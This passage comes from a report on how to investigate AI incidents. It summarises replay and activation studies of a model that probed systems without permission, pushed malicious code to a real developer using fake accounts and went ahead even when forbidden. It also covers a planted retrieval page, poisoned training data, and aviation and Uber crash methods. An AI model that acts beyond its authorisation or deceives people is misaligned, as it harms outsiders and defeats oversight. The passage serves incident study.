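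| Banner saying that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, and further proof that the company was real made almost none. None of the original prompts listed which systems were in scope, and this omission probably contributed to the incident. It does not fully excuse the model's behavior, because the model questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. The percentages in the table suggest 48 runs per condition. If so, the true rate for the condition with a 0% result could be as high as about 6%.

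Anthropic's most encouraging result in July came from a single run, in which the internal research model stopped without prompting once it recognised a real company. That run turned out to be unusual: in replays from the same moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Even a low rate might add up over a long task. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the decisions were closely linked, so that a model that carried on once would nearly always carry on again, the chance would stay much closer to 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which assumption is more accurate.

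The same model behaved much better when the researchers changed its instructions to let it end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. The model in the January incident had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The lack of a working way to quit looks like a contributing factor in both cases.

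Resampling also has limits. The edited text may look artificial, and in longer replays another Claude model has to invent the tools' responses. The transcript also includes everything the model did before the cut, so a run may continue harmful behaviour that a fresh start would never have produced. Anthropic relied on automated graders and could not check all their verdicts by hand. It is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort the rates in both conditions.

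### Reading activations

The fourth method examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used its tool for translating activations into text and another that measures how closely they resemble those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the second tool found signals associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

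These results are consistent with the model having doubts that it did not write down, but the evidence is weak. The first tool can produce false claims, and the second reduces a complicated state to single words. Some descriptions were of the model building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that these may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

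Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is debatable here because both methods depend on the model reporting accurately, and the dispute was about whether Mythos 5's reports were accurate. The resampling results are stronger evidence in this case because they measure what the model did.

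### A similar incident in the United Kingdom

Another case is a partial check on these findings. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real developer's software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so an accidentally open connection cannot explain the incident.

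Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary the model would read of its earlier work, adding information indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They tested nine levels, from 0 to 16 added pieces of information, and ran 25 replays at each with simulated tools. They also separately asked the model about the situation.

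With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it went ahead in 3 runs out of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is high when the attack is explicitly forbidden.

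Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The edits in this study and in Anthropic's both changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did. This agreement gives the finding some support because AISI designed its own experiments, but the two analyses were not wholly separate. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's work as independent, while Järviniemi and colleagues say that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings.

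### Whether newer models behave better

An investigator can also replay an incident with a different model. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. On the next turn, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. On the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. The replays of the newer models covered only one turn and started from another model's actions, so they are a poor guide to what those models would do in a task of their own.

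Both organisations therefore also built complete simulated tasks. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, including deceiving a person or faking an identity. AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, so its rates should be lower.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
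| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is a single run out of 300. AISI gave Opus 4.8 only 200 runs, and a test of that size would miss behaviour this rare more often than not. Opus 5.5, a still newer model, did not show the behaviour in 300 runs, but that is also too few to establish that it is safer than Mythos 5.1.

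The improvement since Mythos 5 is too large to be chance, but its cause is unsettled. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, and far more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models.

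Simulation can also make a model more likely to act harmfully. In Anthropic's tests, the models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that at least part of their surroundings was fake. Some of those runs might not have ended in harm if the surroundings had been real.

### What training does not explain

Replay can identify the conditions under which a model misbehaves without revealing how the model came to behave that way. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

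Milder forms of arguing past rules fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training. If reinforcement learning had rewarded the habit, it should have become more common, so the records do not support a simple version of that theory. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes came from tasks whose intended solution did not work. The excuse resembles the one in the incident, but it also became less common during training.

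Flawed training tasks remain a possible cause. Anthropic deliberately trained another model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary models did so. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic describes the link to Mythos 5 as a hypothesis.

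Anthropic has better evidence about what would have reduced the problem. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. A checkpoint from midway through training averaged 5.2. Further training with a wider range of these tasks lowered the average to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The tasks therefore seem to be an effective remedy, but the comparison doesn't show where the habit came from, because the model already had it at the midpoint.

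Outsiders have not yet been able to check most of this. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. By early December 2026, METR had not published a review of the incidents. Two other METR publications from the autumn are on different topics. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about the speed of research. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of that model's reasoning, but nobody outside the company can repeat the work on activations without the weights.

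## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

The insurer's investigator has replay results, login records, an approval form and a breakdown of errors by type of claim. The investigator must now decide which explanation the evidence favours, how strongly, and how to word the finding. Of the 6 extra percentage points of errors, 2.625 come from a rise in errors within each type of claim, which the change in the mix of claims does not explain.

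### Comparing the explanations

An investigator with a favourite explanation will usually find plenty of evidence that fits it, but much of that evidence may fit its rivals just as well. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes a way to avoid this mistake, written for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency. In condensed form, the method in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* is:

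1. List every reasonable explanation, with help from people of different backgrounds.
2. For each one, write down what you would expect to see, and not to see, if it were true.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and ask whether it fits each explanation.
4. Set aside evidence that fits all of them equally.
5. Try to reject explanations instead of confirming them.
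6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the leading one.

Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to separate the explanations. A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill, but poor evidence of which illness it is. The rise in wrongful denials is like the fever:

| Evidence | Tampering | Specification error | World change | Malfunction |
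|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rose within each type of claim | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The running version also does worse on spring claims | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| A genuine approval record matches the new instruction | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Restoring only the old instruction returns the error rate on spring claims to 5% | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |

Tampering here means that someone without authority wrote the new instruction. Planting the page was a separate act, and it did not measurably raise the error rate in the replay. Specification error is the only explanation that doesn't conflict with the evidence.

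Heuer also distinguishes an unproven explanation, which lacks supporting evidence, from a disproved one, which conflicts with the evidence. The distinction matters most for tampering, because a competent intruder tries not to leave evidence. A clean login record does not disprove an intrusion if the intruder could have edited it.

The table is a good way to sort evidence but a poor way to estimate probabilities, because counting conflicts ignores how strong each one is and how likely each explanation was to begin with. In an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, those who used the method were much better at recognising which clues were informative, but they were less likely to use base rates and their probability estimates were no more accurate (Dhami et al., 2019).

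### Bayes' rule on the unexplained errors

Bayes' rule takes account of both the strength of the evidence and the starting probabilities. The investigator multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the total of all the products makes the results add up to 100%. For the insurer's 2.625 points:

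| | Tampering | Specification error | World change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of the replay result | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the approval record | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.004 | 0.324 | 0.0405 |
| Final probability | 1% | 88% | 11% |

The products add up to 0.3685, so the probability of a specification error is 0.324 ÷ 0.3685, or 88%.

The replay result is the rise from 5% to 7.25% on archived claims. If the replay were certain to be accurate, the likelihood of this result under world change would be near zero. It is 0.1 instead because the copy of the system may have been flawed or the rechecking inconsistent. The likelihood of the approval record under tampering is 0.05 because an intruder could have used a manager's account, or slipped the wording into an edit that managers approved for another purpose.

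Neither piece of evidence would be enough alone. With only the replay, tampering would still have a probability of 16%. With only the approval record, specification error and world change would be tied at about 50% each.

An investigator who strongly suspected an attack might start with 50% for tampering and 25% for each of the other two causes. The result would be about 9% for tampering, 81% for specification error and 10% for world change. Two people who disagreed sharply at the start would therefore end up fairly close.

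All the starting probabilities and likelihoods are judgements. The replay measured the error rates, and the investigator can check whether the approval record is authentic. But nobody has measured how often intruders leave a convincing approval record, and the public incident catalogues don't supply the starting probabilities.

The result depends heavily on the 0.05. If the approval system were weak enough to raise that figure to 0.3, the suspicious investigator would put the probability of tampering at 37% and of specification error at 56%. The other investigator would still put specification error at 83%. Checking the approval record against logs that the suspects couldn't edit would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than arguing about the starting figures.

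Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is fixed. If the investigator ran the same copy of the system again and counted the result as new evidence, the probability of a specification error would rise from 88% to 97%, even though a flaw in the copy would have spoiled both runs.

Leaving out an explanation can be worse. If malfunction had a starting probability of 10%, with the other explanations reduced in proportion, and it made both pieces of evidence as likely as specification error does, its final probability would be 18%. The investigator can largely dismiss malfunction here only because restoring the old instruction returned the error rate to 5%. A fault elsewhere in the running version would have remained after that change.

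Finally, the calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true. It would not work for the full 6-point increase, which had two causes.

### The insurer's finding

The investigator could write:

> Wrongful denials rose from 5% of claims in the spring to 11% in the summer. Two changes contributed. Storm claims, which the system already judged badly, made up a larger share of the total. Managers also approved an instruction to deny any claim with a missing document, which conflicted with the policy. The larger share of storm claims alone would have added about 300 wrongful denials, and the instruction alone about 225. About 75 more occurred only because the two changes coincided. Someone also added a page to the retrieval store without authorisation. The page had no measurable effect on the overall rate, but it may have caused individual denials.

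The 2.625 points in the calculation are the instruction's own 2.25 plus half of the 0.75 that needed both causes.

These statements rest on different kinds of evidence. Reviewers counted the wrongful denials, and the replay measured the instruction's effect. The 88% applies only to the conclusion that an approved instruction caused the rise within each type of claim, not to the whole finding.

### Standards of proof

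Whether 88% is enough depends on the purpose of the inquiry, because a mistaken finding does more damage in some settings than in others. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), by Michael Walker and Kym Bills, explains the standard used by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents. The ATSB counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred, where "probably" means a probability above 66%.

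| Setting | Standard | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Balance of probabilities | Above 50% |
| Some US civil cases | Clear and convincing evidence | About 66% |
| ATSB investigation | Probable or likely | Above 66% |
| Criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% or more |

The percentages for courts come from American research into how people understand the standards. Courts are reluctant to use numbers. On these figures, 88% and 81% would both meet every standard except the criminal one. Both count as "likely" on the scale in the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, where "very likely" begins at 90%.

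Walker and Bills chose a 66% threshold as a compromise. Requiring near-certainty would leave most reports with few contributing factors and little for the industry to learn from. A 50% threshold would include factors with only a weak connection to the accident, because the ATSB judges each link in a chain separately.

Two links that are each 67% likely can have a combined probability of only 45%. Suppose it is 70% likely that the insurer's savings target led managers to write the instruction, and 88% likely that the instruction raised the error rate. Each link passes the ATSB's threshold, but the combined probability is about 62%. An investigator could call the target a contributing factor in the ATSB's sense, but should not say that it probably caused the denials.

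Readers can easily miss that difference. After a fatal crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, in 2005, the ATSB found that weaknesses in the aviation regulator's oversight had contributed to its failure to detect problems at the airline. The regulator's head publicly denied that the regulator had caused the pilots' errors, a claim the ATSB had not made. The regulator also objected to the standard of proof. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that a government review and a state coroner later found most of the criticism of the ATSB's framework unwarranted.

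A probability above the threshold is not always enough, because the evidence behind it also matters. Walker and Bills give the example of an engine type in which one manufacturing fault causes 51% of failures. That figure alone would not justify blaming the fault for the next failure. Similarly, a catalogue in which most AI failures involved no attacker can't establish that the insurer's failure involved none.

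Australian civil courts usually apply the same standard of proof to a serious allegation as to any other, but expect stronger evidence. Accusing a named claims handler of planting the page would require more than their username in a log, particularly when the handler was on leave. The ATSB does not generally apply this rule, because its investigations do not assign blame.

Investigators should also be careful with the phrase "the most likely explanation". If three explanations have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the leading one is still more likely to be false than true.

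### Three levels of confidence about one incident

An investigator's access also limits how confident a finding can be. In the example of the financial firm that Dehghantanha and Homayoun give, the AI assistant eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction, and the three parties reach these conclusions:

| Investigator | Main evidence | What the evidence supports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
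| Developer | A trace from the behaviour to poisoned training examples | Poisoned data caused the behaviour | High |
| Firm | Logs, and a test of a suspicious document | The document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Tests on a surrogate, a model that imitates the original | The harm is systematic, but its source is unclear | Low |

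The three conclusions are compatible. In its final report, the firm uses the developer's evidence as well as its own, and rates its confidence in each claim separately. It has high confidence in the claim about poisoned data and medium confidence in the claim about the route through its own system. It has low confidence in the claim about the behaviour seen from outside, because the developer has since changed the model.

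That last grade wrongly combines two claims. If the firm saved the assistant's messages, it can be very confident that the harmful behaviour occurred. But the update may have made it impossible to reproduce the behaviour and test its cause.

Grading by access is also only a rough guide. The developer's high confidence rests on methods that the firm can't check. The insurer can reach a fairly strong conclusion without inspecting the weights, because the main suspected cause is an instruction it wrote itself. It needs the developer only to keep the old model available for the replay. A useful report would state the evidence for each claim and who could check it, and would define "high" and "medium" as ranges of probability, as the ATSB does with "likely".

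### Using a repair as a test

Fixing the suspected cause also tests the diagnosis. Walker and Bills call the principle reversibility: if investigators remove a factor, does the problem shrink? They give the example of an aircraft's navigation equipment that behaves erratically until a passenger's electronic device stops running. The three explanations for an AI failure call for different repairs:

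| Diagnosis | Repair | Expected result if the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Rotate credentials (replace passwords and keys) and remove what the intruder planted | The harm stops and no new unauthorised changes appear |
| Specification error | Correct the objective or instruction | Errors fall on old and new cases alike |
| World change | Retrain the model on current data | Errors fall mainly on the new kinds of case |

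Rotating credentials keeps an intruder out but doesn't undo what they did. The planted page would stay in the store and could keep affecting claims, so continued harm after the rotation would not rule out tampering. Retraining needs correct answers as well as recent data. If the developer trained the model on the system's own summer decisions, the model would learn to repeat the wrongful denials.

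The investigator should predict how much a repair will help before making it. If the insurer restores the old instruction while the storms continue, the error rate should fall from 11% to about 8%, not to 5%. A fall to 8% would support the finding that two factors contributed. Someone who expected the instruction to account for the whole increase would wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

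A repair can also appear to work when it has done nothing. Suppose the insurer only rotates its credentials, and the storms end the same week. The mix of claims returns to normal, and the error rate falls from 11% to 7.25% even though the bad instruction is still in place. Managers who suspected an intruder would wrongly take the drop as confirmation. Comparing errors within each type of claim would expose the mistake, because the rate for routine claims would still be 6% instead of 4%.

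A repair can work and still hide the cause. Adding an instruction to the system prompt to ignore demands for a second surgeon's opinion could stop the planted page from causing denials without revealing that anyone had planted it. Retraining might weaken an undiscovered backdoor, and the developer would then credit the new data for the improvement. An intruder who notices the investigation may also stop for a while.

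The insurer can protect patients quickly and still learn which repair worked if it makes every sensible repair to the live system immediately and tests each one separately on the preserved copy. If the live repairs have to reach hospitals in stages anyway, the hospitals still waiting can serve as a comparison group.

### Hindsight and early fixation

Once people know that the instruction led to wrongful denials, they tend to think the managers who approved it should have seen the danger. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. It favours a finding of specification error, because almost any decision that came before a harm can look like a mistake afterwards.

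To check whether the danger was as obvious as it now seems, investigators can mix the approval file with files for edits that caused no trouble and give them all to an experienced reviewer who doesn't know the outcome. If the reviewer doesn't pick out the instruction, the danger was probably less obvious at the time. The instruction may still have been wrong, because that depends on whether it conflicted with the policy, not on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

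Hindsight can also affect the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. After seeing the replay result, an investigator may feel that a specification error was bound to produce it and raise the result's likelihood under that hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.99. Writing down the likelihoods before the replay prevents this.

Early fixation means settling on a cause too soon. Heuer describes analysts who take the first explanation that seems good enough and stop looking, which he calls satisficing. Reporting deadlines add pressure to settle early, because investigators must give an account of the incident before anyone has tested the causes. Labelling a cause as provisional helps keep the question open. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a classification scheme that marks each technical cause of failure as "known" or "potential".

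The ATSB also requires investigators to support every key finding with an evidence table. For each item, they record its strengths and weaknesses and whether it supports or opposes the finding. They must include all contrary evidence and consider what they expected to find but did not. For example, the instruction can explain the insurer's wrong denials only if enough of the wrongly denied files lacked a document. If too few did, the investigator should reopen the question, even after a convincing replay.

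### When to report the cause as undetermined

An investigator should report a cause as undetermined if no explanation reaches the required standard, or if the leading one reaches it only because of an assumption that nobody can check. For example, Walker and Bills write that many experts may have thought poor teamwork between the pilots a likely factor in the Lockhart River crash. But there was no cockpit voice recording, and the ATSB decided it didn't have enough evidence to make that finding.

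The insurer would face the same problem if the developer had deleted the summer's model before anyone could replay it. With only the approval record as evidence, the investigator would put specification error and a changed world at about 50% each, but could still report that tampering with the instruction was very unlikely. The report would then call only the choice between the other two causes "undetermined", which is more informative than applying that label to the whole incident.

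A factor may need fixing even when investigators can't tell whether it contributed to the incident. The ATSB includes such factors in its category "other factor that increased risk". The planted page belongs there, as does a retrieval store that accepts pages from any staff login. The insurer should secure the store whether or not it can show that the page changed any decision.

The report should also name the missing evidence, so others can reopen the question if it turns up. In the knee patient's case, this may be the log of the model's context window. If nobody can reconstruct what the model read, the investigator can tell the patient that the denial was wrong, but not whether the page or the instruction caused it.

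## Investigating the organisation, as aviation boards do

According to the finding, an approved instruction caused many of the insurer's wrongful denials. The finding does not explain why managers approved the instruction without testing it on old claims, or why nobody noticed the harm for three months. Aviation investigators treat such failures as part of an accident's cause, so they examine the people who designed, approved and supervised a machine as well as the machine itself.

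### How an aviation board works

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to its founding convention. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, through an authority independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator. That authority must have unrestricted access to the evidence.

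In the United States this authority is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It doesn't write safety regulations, so it can criticise the agencies that do without criticising its own work. It can also subpoena records and testimony. An investigator with that power could examine the model that ran in the summer without permission from the insurer's developer.

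The companies under investigation have much of the expertise, so the NTSB makes them "parties". A party provides engineers and documents for the fact-finding and may propose findings, but it has no role in the Board's analysis or its vote on the cause. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for releasing information the Board had not yet checked (Tesla said it had withdrawn). One weakness of this system is that the people who know most about a fault may also have the most to lose, while the victims' families are not parties.

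The Board does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Staff may speak more freely if nobody can use the report to sue their employer. Courts and prosecutors deal with blame separately.

Each recommendation has a number and a named recipient, and the Board publishes whether it finds the reply acceptable. On 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, about a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and asked for a response within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied on day 86. The Board cannot force anyone to adopt a recommendation, but a refusal goes on the public record.

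### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is one of the fullest public investigations of a death involving an AI system. The table combines its timings with details from DeepLearning.AI's *Blind Spot*:

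| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Kept changing the classification, and restarted its tracking each time | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Found her partly in the car's lane, took her to be stationary and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
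| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, but did not brake hard | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Reached for the wheel |
| 0.02 | Still slowing gradually | Began to steer left |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her from about 110 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 30 metres. The software then failed to work out where she was going. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. According to Smart Cities Dive, Uber had not programmed the software to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk.

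Uber's engineers had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, because false alarms could make the car brake erratically. The system waited a second and relied on the operator to take over. By a rough calculation, braking hard 1.2 seconds before the crash would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, or somewhat more given the time brakes take to act. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted a collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever its own system was driving.

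Both the missing allowance for pedestrians and the braking rule were specification errors, because the car did what its engineers had designed it to do. A changed world is a poor explanation. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in a day, although a nearby musical event probably inflated the number. The central reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path.

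### Joining technical and organisational causes

A purely technical report could have ended with the software. The NTSB asked why a company would put that software on a public road with one distracted person as the only backup:

| What went wrong in the car | Decision behind it | Failure in the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not predict the woman's path | Testing went ahead despite the software's limits | Uber did not adequately assess the risk of those limits |
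| The car did not brake hard | Engineers left emergencies to the operator and switched off Volvo's systems | Nobody fully replaced the protection that this removed |
| The operator was not watching the road | One person had to monitor a car that usually drove itself | Managers removed the second operator and rarely checked the camera footage |

The operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This lapse was foreseeable, but Uber had nothing in place to catch it. The company had moved from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, and Fortune (2019) reports that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A second operator might have noticed the phone, and a manager reviewing the video could have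 found the habit earlier.

The Board also criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process for such tests, and NHTSA for letting companies decide whether to submit a safety assessment. Only one of its six recommendations went to Uber.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The law requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause. In the Tempe crash, it chose the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

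The two categories differ more in emphasis than in logic. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber also told the Board that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that is right, preventing either failure would probably have prevented the death, so both pass the but-for test, and calling one of them the probable cause is a judgement about which matters most.

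That judgement can affect how people remember an accident. A headline writer who reads only the first sentence will blame the woman with the phone, although most of the report is about the company. Australia's ATSB lists contributing factors without choosing a probable cause, which seems a better model for AI incidents. If the insurer's report named the approved instruction as the probable cause, readers might overlook the three-month delay in checking its effects.

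### CAST step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a method for examining a whole organisation in this way, called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sets out the model of accidents behind it. In that model, safety depends on people and machines keeping a system within certain limits, called safety constraints. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, even if every part worked as designed. For the insurer, the five steps would be:

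1. **Assemble the facts.** The investigator sets the boundary of the system, describes the loss and states the hazard, the dangerous condition that made the loss possible. A course exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare warns that the hazard has to describe the overall system and not one component. "The prompt is too strict" would fail this test. "The insurer denies valid claims and does not find out" would pass. The investigator then lists the events without judging them, and writes down the questions that each one raises.
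2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who directs whom, each party's responsibilities and what feedback returns. Here the regulator oversees the insurer's directors, the directors set targets for managers, and the managers write instructions for the AI agent. Feedback on wrongful denials comes from appeals and the recheck at the end of the quarter. The diagram would show that managers could change the prompt in a day but had to wait up to three months for reliable news of the result.
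3. **Examine each part, starting at the bottom.** For each person, team or machine, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, how it contributed, what information it acted on and why its actions made sense at the time. The managers may have thought that a missing document usually meant an invalid claim. If so, the investigator asks where they got that idea, and whether anyone had evidence against it.
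4. **Look for flaws in the whole structure.** These include poor communication, conflicting goals, a weak safety culture and gradual change. The developer may have assumed that the insurer tested every new prompt, while the insurer assumed that the developer's tests covered them.
5. **Recommend changes and check that they work.** Each recommendation needs somebody responsible for it and a way to measure its effect.

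In the last step, the investigator might recommend rechecking 200 random claims every week. At the spring error rate of 5%, reviewers would expect to find 10 wrongful denials. If finding 17 or more triggered an inquiry, a false alarm would occur about once every 40 weeks. At an error rate of 11%, the check would have about a 90% chance of triggering an inquiry in the first week. Such a check would have shortened the harm under any of the three explanations.

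CAST takes time and requires access to managers as well as machines. The blog Entropic Thoughts defends this effort, arguing that studying fewer accidents in depth can prevent more accidents than studying many superficially, which tends only to cover up symptoms. That argument works best if the investigator chooses the cases well, since a thorough study of one strange incident might teach the insurer little about its everyday mistakes.

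### Five whys and Why-Because Analysis

The "five whys", a technique from Toyota's factories, is much quicker. The investigator asks why the problem happened, then asks why about each answer, usually about five times. The agent denied the claim because a form was missing. The missing form mattered because of the new instruction. Managers wrote that instruction to save money, because the directors had set a savings target.

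This is easy to follow and may well be true, but it produces a single line of causes that can't easily include the storms, the planted page or the slow recheck. Another investigator could start with the same denial, ask why nobody noticed that the missing form was minor, and conclude that the cause was staff training.

Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed at Bielefeld University in Germany, replaces the line with a graph. The investigator starts from the harm and adds its causes, then their causes. Each link has to pass the but-for test. The investigator also asks whether the listed causes would together have been enough. If not, the graph is missing a cause. The roughly 75 denials that needed both the storms and the new instruction would have arrows from both.

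The graph is better than CAST for checking a disputed causal claim. Like every but-for test, it works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. It also shows a missing safeguard only if the investigator thinks to include it, whereas CAST prompts the investigator to look for missing controls at every level. An investigator can use CAST to identify possible organisational factors, then use the graph to test whether they affected the harm.

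### Where the search for a root cause stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator must decide where to stop. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that people tend to stop when they reach a cause that is familiar or that they know how to fix. Critics of root-cause analysis conclude that a "root" cause is partly a product of the method. The Tempe inquiry could have ended with the operator, the software, the company, the state or the federal regulator, and each account would have contained true statements.

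An investigation can also stop early for political reasons, since a company may prefer to blame an employee who broke a rule, and a regulator may prefer to blame the company. In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat human error as a symptom to be explained, and leave blame to the courts because it gets in the way of understanding what happened.

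Defenders of causal investigation can reply that where to stop is a judgement, but whether a particular causal link holds, such as whether Uber removed the second operator, is a question of fact. An investigation also has to stop somewhere if anyone is to act on it, and a sensible place is with the last party that could realistically have prevented the harm. For this reason, the NTSB made recommendations to parties beyond the operator and Uber.

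Going further back has a drawback too, because the evidence usually gets weaker with each step, as it did with the insurer's savings target. Blaming "culture" without naming a decision gives an explanation that is as hard to test as one based on a machine's "motives". Investigators can limit these problems by stating where they stopped and whether they did so because they lacked evidence, lacked time or had a limit imposed on them.

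### A causal framework for AI agents

Accident boards already have standard lists of human errors to consider, and Ezell and colleagues propose a similar list for AI agents. It draws on a system from aviation that sorts causes into four levels, from organisational influences down to a person's unsafe act. Their own framework has three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example from the insurer |
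|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | The instruction to deny incomplete claims |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent receives | The planted page and the new discharge form |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action | Overlooking the surgeon's reasons |

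The term "cognitive error" refers to a visible flaw in the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. These errors come last in the causal chain and usually result from the other two kinds of factor. If the agent overlooks the surgeon's reasons, the investigator still has to find out what in the system or its inputs made that likely.

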